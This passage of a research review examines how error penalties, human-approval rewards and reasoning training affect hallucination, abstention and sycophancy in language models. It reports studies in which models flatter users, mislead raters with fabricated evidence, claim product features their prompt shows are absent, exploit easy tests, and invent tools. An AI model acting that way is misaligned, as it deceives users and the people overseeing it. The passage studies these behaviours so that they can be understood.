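Error penalties can also make a model abstain too often. Che and colleagues consider training questions so hard that answering all of them would lose points on average. Training then lowers the model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it would get right. In their analysis, if the model answers with probability a, both the push from the reward and the pull of the KL penalty back towards the starting model contain the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, both are too weak to quickly restore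 its tendency to answer.

Che and colleagues saw this happen in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On one group of questions, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was right 94–97% of the time. A larger model, which they trained only once, recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers chose the mix of questions to meet the conditions of their proof, so the experiment shows that such a collapse can happen, but not how common it is. They acknowledge that others have used a penalty of 1 to reduce hallucination without causing runaway refusal.

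GRPO can also change the effective penalty. Suppose 15 of 16 sampled replies are abstentions and one is an answer. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the answer gets about +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whether L is 1, 3 or 9. Training then behaves as if L were 1, with a threshold of 50%. If a developer had set L = 3, training would encourage answers with a 60% chance of being right, even though each has an expected score of −0.6.

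### Can models act on a stated penalty?

Models can keep guessing even when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models from 2025 with stated penalties of up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept answering almost every question. GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% at penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold is at least 91%.

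Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found much the same in 11 leading models tested on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) also reports that models choose irrationally between answering and refusing, at both low and high stakes.

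Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards giving any answer over giving none. The results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because these models had also been pretrained and, in most cases, trained with several kinds of reward.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues instead that a language model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer, so rewarding abstention can't teach it when to abstain. One result from Wang and colleagues gives this some support. They replaced each model's own decision about whether to answer with the threshold rule, applied to the model's stated confidence. At high penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models lost fewer points but still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was too high to be a safe guide on such hard questions.

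The objection goes too far in claiming that models can't learn the difference. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1, and the model then abstained on 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. A model with no information about its chances of being right would have abstained equally often on both. However, a puzzle's difficulty is visible in the question, whereas a question about an obscure scientist's doctorate may look no harder than one about a famous scientist's.

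### Best guesses and stakes

A guess is sometimes more useful to the user than an abstention. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may be glad of a guess with a 20% chance of being right, because checking it takes seconds and a wrong suggestion does little harm. For this user, L is close to zero and answer-matching gives the right incentive. The harm comes from stating the guess as a fact. If training scores confidence instead, the user still gets the guess, with a warning that it is probably wrong, and can decide what to do with it. A developer can also hide answers below a chosen confidence without training the model to refuse.

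Developers have to choose the size of the error penalty, L, before training. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest 1 for help with homework, which gives a confidence threshold of 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives 99%. In their puzzle experiments, no single value of L was best for every use. The model trained with no penalty averaged 0.84 points when errors weren't penalized in scoring and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. A model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 under the same 20-point penalty.

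Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. A single policy of answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold is then best at every threshold. They argue that without a stated threshold, no single model can be best for everyone unless it is always right. A policy that adapts to the threshold may be hard to teach, however. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it did not match the separate models they had trained for each penalty.

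## Experiments on human approval: do people reward convincing answers over true ones?

Rewarding human approval can encourage a model to make things up, depending on which false claims raters notice and how they treat "I don't know". In experiments since 2023, raters have preferred true answers more often than not, but have missed many errors, especially in confidently worded answers.

### Corrections against agreement

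Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reward it. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared two replies written by a language model, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. They used a reward model's scores to pick the agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access.

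The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which were the ones that Anthropic's model Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeable reply above an unexplained correction 95% of the time, which probably reflects a preference for detail as much as for agreement.

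The test was deliberately hard, since ordinary replies are rarely selected as the best of 4,096. But the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and users who do may like being corrected less.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances of being chosen, but no single feature changed those chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

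Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, but this analysis did not separate cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three datasets. A language model graded how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the reply that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less. The last column covers only comparisons in which the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

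| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the prompt | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site, voting on replies to their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets the most common result was a tie. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena the gap was about 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but in those cases there is good reason to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right for the average comparison, but the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is large. This may be because the voters there were judging replies to their own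 prompts, and people may be more forgiving of agreement with their own mistakes. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the replies, so comparing them can't show whether that is the cause.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether the tone of an answer affects how many errors raters find. They instructed five language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked the outputs that contained factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves.

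| Tone | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. If every output the crowdworkers marked was faulty, they found just over half of the faulty outputs in the cautious group, about a fifth in the group with no instruction, and less than a tenth in the assertive group. These shares are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs for each tone and acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased, but the difference between cautious and assertive answers is large.

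The crowdworkers' instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they lacked time or a reason to spend it on checking. They earned 60 pence for each pair of replies, and the median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group of raters for overall scores from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. A model rewarded with such scores would often do better to invent something than to decline. But the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions, which a model can nearly always attempt, so the experiment didn't measure how raters treat an honest "I don't know" about an obscure fact.

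A reward model can acquire a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality, and that RLHF led models to overstate their confidence. Two ways of correcting the reward for this bias reduced calibration error with little loss of performance.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice options became less well calibrated after pretraining. On part of the MMLU test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 points after the later stages. Those stages included RLHF along with other training, so we can't tell from the plots how much of the loss came from rewarding human approval.

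### Does training exploit what raters miss?

A rater's blind spots affect hallucination only if training favors replies that exploit them. To compare selection by approval with selection by truth, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model told to be sycophantic, then picked the best one using either Claude 2's reward model or an ideal scorer that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time and the ideal scorer about 25%, so the reward model often chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

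In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval instead of selecting from finished replies, and tested the results on people. In one task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers fine-tuned both models on examples, then applied reinforcement learning with stand-ins for human approval.

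For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because participants in a pilot mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

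| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while accuracy barely improved. Participants spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the originals', so less effort doesn't explain their mistakes. In one case, a trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated quotations full of economic figures, and a participant cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The models also fabricated evidence before reinforcement learning, but it was less convincing and sometimes irrelevant.

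Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself. Accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison matters most for judging approval rewards because it changes the reward but keeps the task the same.

The reading experiment had serious faults, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the experiment's code cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fit a limit of 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Training of this kind can teach a model to sound right but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, about 98%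 of the model's answers were the same letter.

They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes by switching to the newer Llama 3.1, giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and prompting the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they left out some of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased.

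Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who don't have time to read it.

The original result on the reading task is therefore poor evidence about well-built RLHF, but the repaired experiment does not settle whether people reward convincing answers over true ones. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, so nobody knows how often readers would accept the 28% of answers that were still wrong. They also did not rerun the programming task, where the code cut about a third of the prompts and limited the length of the programs.

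The faulty version also resembles questions like the one about Kalai's dissertation, where the model and the rater may both lack the answer. The result may be a fair warning about such questions, even if it has little bearing on tasks where the evidence is available. The newer model's behaviour without the passages weakens that warning, but if reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the arguments could still be becoming more persuasive.

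### When the model has the facts

In the faulty reading task, the model usually couldn't know the answer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that has the facts. It advises a shopper who wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The assistant's prompt includes a table of each product's features, while the shopper sees only the price.

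The same group had trained the models for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025). The training simulated RLHF without human raters. A larger language model played the shopper, compared two pieces of advice and chose the more satisfying one before learning whether the product met the request. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the shopper that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF |
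|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row comes closest to hallucination, because the model had no information and made a factual claim anyway. In the last row, it contradicted information in its prompt.

To find out whether the training had confused the model, Liang and colleagues asked it separately, in multiple-choice form, whether each statement was true. They took the probability it gave to the answer as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

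1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means the model's claims always match its beliefs or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means the claims and beliefs are unrelated. After RLHF, the index rose by about 0.29. The model still answered multiple-choice questions about the facts fairly well, but its claims to the shopper depended much less on those facts.

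Multiple-choice probabilities are a rough measure of belief, and the models were small. The simulated shopper also had no way to check a claim, which makes the set-up close to a worst case. The effect was very large under these conditions. *RLHS* also reports that models trained this way did worse than the original models on tests of truthfulness and hallucination unrelated to shopping.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

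OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

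The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

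User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

This is the clearest public case of the problem in a widely used product, but it's weak evidence about the size of the effect. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company published no test of the thumbs-up reward alone and didn't report whether false statements of fact became more common. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice, but they distinguish it from standard RLHF, in which paid annotators make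 the choices.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled test of how a slight bias in the reward affects a model. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using a language model as the judge. They chose 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions that promoted it and another that promoted its opposite. The instructions promoting social harmony favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong.

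After 10 training steps, the models trained to promote the values gave unwarranted agreement 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap grew steadily to 3 points after 1,000 steps (39.9% against 36.9%) and appeared for all 20 values. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%, so most of this small model's unwarranted agreement did not come from the tilted instructions.

Sycophancy varies widely between newer models. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, on 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, and found rates from 0.2% to 48%. The two studies used tests too different to show a trend, but the lowest rates in the second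 show that an assistant can largely avoid sycophancy on that kind of test.

The same model can also become more sycophantic without any change in training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 points for GPT-4o mini.

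### When approval tracks truth

RLHF has also made models more truthful. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported results for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human comparisons of answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where replies should use only the supplied text, it made up information in 21% of replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

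InstructGPT made up information less often than GPT-3, but this isn't evidence that approval rewards reduced invention, because InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The version with fine-tuning alone invented details less often than the one that went on to RLHF. TruthfulQA is better evidence in favour of approval rewards, since an educated rater would recognise many of its misconceptions.

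Sharma and colleagues also found that optimizing for a reward model had mixed effects. When they used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what they wanted to hear. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or fine-tuning must have contributed.

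Approval seems to match truth most closely when the judge can see the evidence. In the repaired reading experiment, for example, a reward model trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes raised accuracy by 23 points without an answer key, once it was given the passage. Its judgements must have depended substantially on whether the argument fitted the text.

Showing raters the consequences can have the same effect. In *RLHS*, the simulated shopper's satisfaction rose during ordinary RLHF while the value of its purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. When the shopper learned how a purchase had turned out before giving feedback, it still rewarded whatever it liked, but it no longer liked false promises, so satisfaction and value rose together.

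Time matters as well. In the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answers, so people can evidently judge these questions when they have time to be careful. Readers with three minutes misjudged 41–43% of answers even before the reinforcement learning, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. None of these studies gave some raters more time or better sources than others for judging the same answers, which would show how much each helps.

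Developers can also ask raters to check a reply against a list of possible errors before scoring it. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters who did this gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. Each judgement costs more this way, and raters can still miss an invented fact when checking for factuality, as most did when the reply was worded assertively.

The dissertation question meets few of these conditions. The prompt contains no text to check the answer against, nothing happens afterwards to expose a false title, and a rater with three minutes to compare two long replies may well choose the one that sounds more certain.

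## Experiments on reasoning training: does it raise or lower hallucination?

Reasoning training mostly rewards answers that match a known correct answer, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. That doesn't guarantee the model will be more truthful on other questions. Researchers have tested this by comparing models before and after reasoning training, and by running the same model with its chain of thought switched on and off. The results are mixed on whether reasoning models get more facts wrong, but they fairly consistently show that the training makes models less likely to say they can't answer.

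### Three ways to train a reasoning model

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared twelve reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly. They grouped the reasoning models by training method. The full pipeline is supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought, followed by RLVR. Some models skip the fine-tuning and use only reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did. Others get only the fine-tuning, usually on chains of thought from a stronger model, which is called distillation.

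The models had to answer from memory. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and the TriviaQA set has 17,944 easier ones. The table shows each counterpart's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

| Recipe | Reasoning model (counterpart) | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-V3) | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Full pipeline | Qwen3-32B, thinking on (thinking off) | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
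| Full pipeline | GLM-4-Z1-9B (GLM-4-9B) | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Full pipeline | GLM-4-Z1-32B (GLM-4-32B-Base) | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero (MiMo-7B-Base) | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero (Qwen2.5-7B) | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B (Qwen2.5-32B) | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (Qwen2.5-14B) | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
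| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (Qwen2.5-32B) | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-8B (Llama-3.1-8B) | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-70B (Llama-3.3-70B) | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B (Qwen3-14B-Base) | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four full-pipeline models beat their counterparts on both tests. All three RL-only models did worse on TriviaQA, and every distilled model's average over the two tests fell. But the larger GLM was the only full-pipeline model compared with a base model. Qwen3-32B is a single set of weights tested with thinking on and off, and Yao and colleagues compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a finished chat model, because running R1's actual base would have cost too much. The full-pipeline gains on SimpleQA were also no more than one point, except for R1's.

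Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy and didn't count abstentions separately. Extra guessing could have raised both accuracy and the number of false answers, as with Model Y in the earlier example, so the gains don't show that full-pipeline models made fewer false statements.

Yao and colleagues also looked for two behaviours in the wrong answers. In "flaw repetition", a model keeps rewording the same mistaken reasoning. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero repeated one unsupported quotation until it reached its length limit, and never answered. In "think-answer mismatch", the answer contradicts the reasoning. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B concluded in its reasoning that it was Freddie Keppard, then answered "Fred Hager".

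On SimpleQA, a language model judge found repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and a mismatch in 4.6%. The figures for GLM-4-Z1-32B, a full-pipeline model, were 5.6% and 1.0%. On TriviaQA, the two behaviours could account for at most about 12 of the 20 points of accuracy that DeepMath-Zero lost. Some of that loss isn't hallucination, because a model that repeats itself until it reaches its length limit doesn't give the user a false answer.

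The study's evidence on confidence varies in quality. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and treated the share of replies giving the most common answer as the model's confidence. By this measure, calibration improved slightly in GLM-4-Z1-32B and worsened in the RL-only and distilled models they tested. They also report that the internal activity of those RL-only and distilled models lost information about uncertainty. However, nine of the ten accuracy figures for the internal activity test match the models' TriviaQA scores to the decimal, which suggests a copying error.

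Simple forgetting doesn't explain the losses well. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters changed nearly 300 times as much on average as DeepMath-Zero's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost accuracy.

### Opposite results from the same pair of models

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached a much more negative conclusion from six pairs of models. Four of their reasoning models were distilled, so Yao and colleagues would also have expected those to do worse. The other two pairs are Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek-V3 with R1. The DeepSeek pair is a full-pipeline pair and appears in both studies. R1 did better than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but Li and Ng found that truthful answers fell from 53.0% with V3 to 45.2% with R1 on TruthfulQA, and from 59.1% to 51.1% on HalluQA, a Chinese test. On HaluEval, where the model has to pick the true answer from two candidates, accuracy fell from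 70.6% to 51.8%.

Since the models are the same, the training recipe can't explain this disagreement. A greater willingness to answer could explain part of it. Extra guesses can only raise accuracy on SimpleQA, but they can lower the score on TruthfulQA, where, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes, a noncommittal reply can count as truthful. However, neither study reports how often R1 abstained, and this explanation doesn't fit HaluEval, where the model only has to choose.

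On HaluEval, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B 14.6%, far below the roughly 50% expected from choosing at random. Either these models consistently chose the false candidate, or many replies failed for another reason, such as ending before the model had chosen. Li and Ng also checked 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from a faulty step in the reasoning, and the second most common problem was a wrong answer after correct reasoning. They didn't check questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so the sample can't show the overall effect of reasoning.

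Their results also include a counterexample. On all three tests, OpenAI's o1 scored about 3 to 8 points higher than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length.

Reinforcement learning can improve factual recall when it trains for recall directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that such training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two factual tests, from 49.4% to 59.9% on TriviaQA and from 21.4% to 34.1% on Natural Questions. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B also improved on both. DeepMath-Zero, which was also trained from Qwen2.5-7B, lost 20 points on TriviaQA, so the effect seems to depend heavily on what the training rewards. On SimpleQA, the scores of all three models in *Beyond Reasoning* stayed within a point of their starting values. That would make sense if the training made stored facts easier to retrieve but couldn't supply facts the models had never learned.

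### Answering questions that have no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) gave an unsolvable problem to a model that had been through standard reinforcement learning on mathematics. Someone writes a run of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The erased number could be worked out if the problem said that the run started at 1, but this detail was left out. The model assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37.

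Unlike Yao and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained the models themselves, so they could compare each one before and after training. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems using PPO, an older alternative to GRPO. Every prompt instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On these solvable problems, the right answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0.

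After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of word problems fell from 30% to 8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused no more than 1% of any set after training. The measure is strict, since only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box count as a refusal, but it was the same before and after training.

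The theory of answer-match rewards predicts this result. Song and colleagues also trained the models with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Refusals then rose steeply in three of the four models. They rose on factual questions as well as on mathematics, so refusal learned in one subject can carry over to another.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a wider range of questions, drawn from 20 datasets. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or clearly warning of uncertainty counts as abstaining. A small language model judged the replies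 and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 after successive training stages to see how each affected abstention. In both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, abstention mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after RLVR. But when the background information lacked a key detail, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples contained few such questions. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning, like RLVR, can teach a model to fill in missing information.

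The study's best-known result is an average 24% drop in abstention after reasoning training. It comes from two models, a distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, a version of Qwen 2.5 32B fine-tuned on reasoning. Neither model had itself gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of RLVR. The chains of thought often contained doubts that the final answers left out.

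### From school mathematics to invented tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether a habit of answering would also lead models to invent tools, such as a program for looking up the time. They wrote requests that each needed a particular tool from a set of 296, then withheld it. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

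They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model improved at mathematics, its hallucination rate rose on both tests. They then trained the same model on tasks that use tools, once with a written thinking step and once without.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination rate, no tools | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
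|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After training without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After training with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning in general. That may be right, but the model without a thinking step also learned much less, as the last column shows, so part of the gap could reflect how far training had progressed. Comparing the two versions at the same reward would help separate these explanations.

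The tests also encourage models to use tools. Requests in the first test include an instruction to use the missing tool, which they name. In the second, the prompt for reasoning models includes instructions to think and then call functions. Some failures may come from following instructions too readily, though the first test used the same requests before and after training. The model doesn't seem to have failed because it became worse at following instructions in general, since its score on IFEval, which measures that ability, fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%.

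*The Missing "I Don't Know"* offers one explanation for both the invented tools and the loss of abstention. Training on GSM8K gives credit only for a matching number, so the model learns to always produce something and keeps doing so when it should decline. This is more plausible because refusals spread from mathematics to factual questions in the experiment by Song and colleagues. A direct test would repeat the GSM8K training with some credit for declining, then count the invented tools.

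### Possible causes within reinforcement learning

Li and Ng propose three ways in which a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer could cause hallucination. The first is unstable learning when right answers are rare. If the model's probability of answering correctly, p, is low, most attempts get a reward of 0 and produce no update in their simplified analysis. Their formulas imply that the standard deviation of an update is √((1 − p)/p) times its average size. This ratio is 1 at p = 50% but about 10 at p = 1%, so training with rare right answers proceeds in large, irregular steps.

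The second is forced randomness. A model has to keep trying different answers to find which one earns the reward, and varied answers include more false ones. Li and Ng's proof assumes that the model explores enough to avoid getting stuck. It doesn't show that real training keeps answers varied, or that the variety lasts into the finished model.

The third is a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Training then has no signal to change the model's behaviour, as in a GRPO group where every answer is wrong.

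Rare rewards and confident wrong answers can explain why training fails to remove a false belief, but not why it would make a model hallucinate more. All three arguments also concern the questions used in training, while the tests mostly cover other material. Li and Ng then proposed a method that checks each step of the reasoning.

Training can reinforce false statements more directly when it rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that answer questions about a supplied text. When a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters answered questions about news articles, 67% of its answers were faithful to the article, but only 6% of its chains of thought were faithful in every sentence. Many of the unfaithful sentences had little to do with the answer, but even when only the steps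 that mattered most to the answer were counted, just 39% of chains were fully faithful.

Nie and colleagues report that rewarding only the outcome made the reasoning chains less faithful. Standard GRPO still raised the share of faithful final answers from 66% to 77%, averaged over five tests, so checking only the answers would have missed the problem. A chain can depart from its source text without being false about the world, but a reward for matching the answer can reinforce either kind of error.

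*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracks the false facts that models generate during training. These appeared in 25–55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning. After reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, models across families and sizes had become much more likely to recall the false facts they had generated. Memorization was just as strong when a model corrected the false fact later in the same chain of thought.

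Unlike Li and Ng's three causes, this process would give the model new false beliefs. It is compatible with the better recall in *Beyond Reasoning*, because training could strengthen both a right answer and the invented details around it. But the evidence consists of multiple-choice tests and the probabilities that models assign to invented facts, so it doesn't show how often users see those facts in answers.

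### Switching the chain of thought on and off

Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought. Comparing the two modes holds the model's parameters constant, which few comparisons of released models can do. But it measures the effect of thinking before answering, not the effect of the training that taught the model to think.

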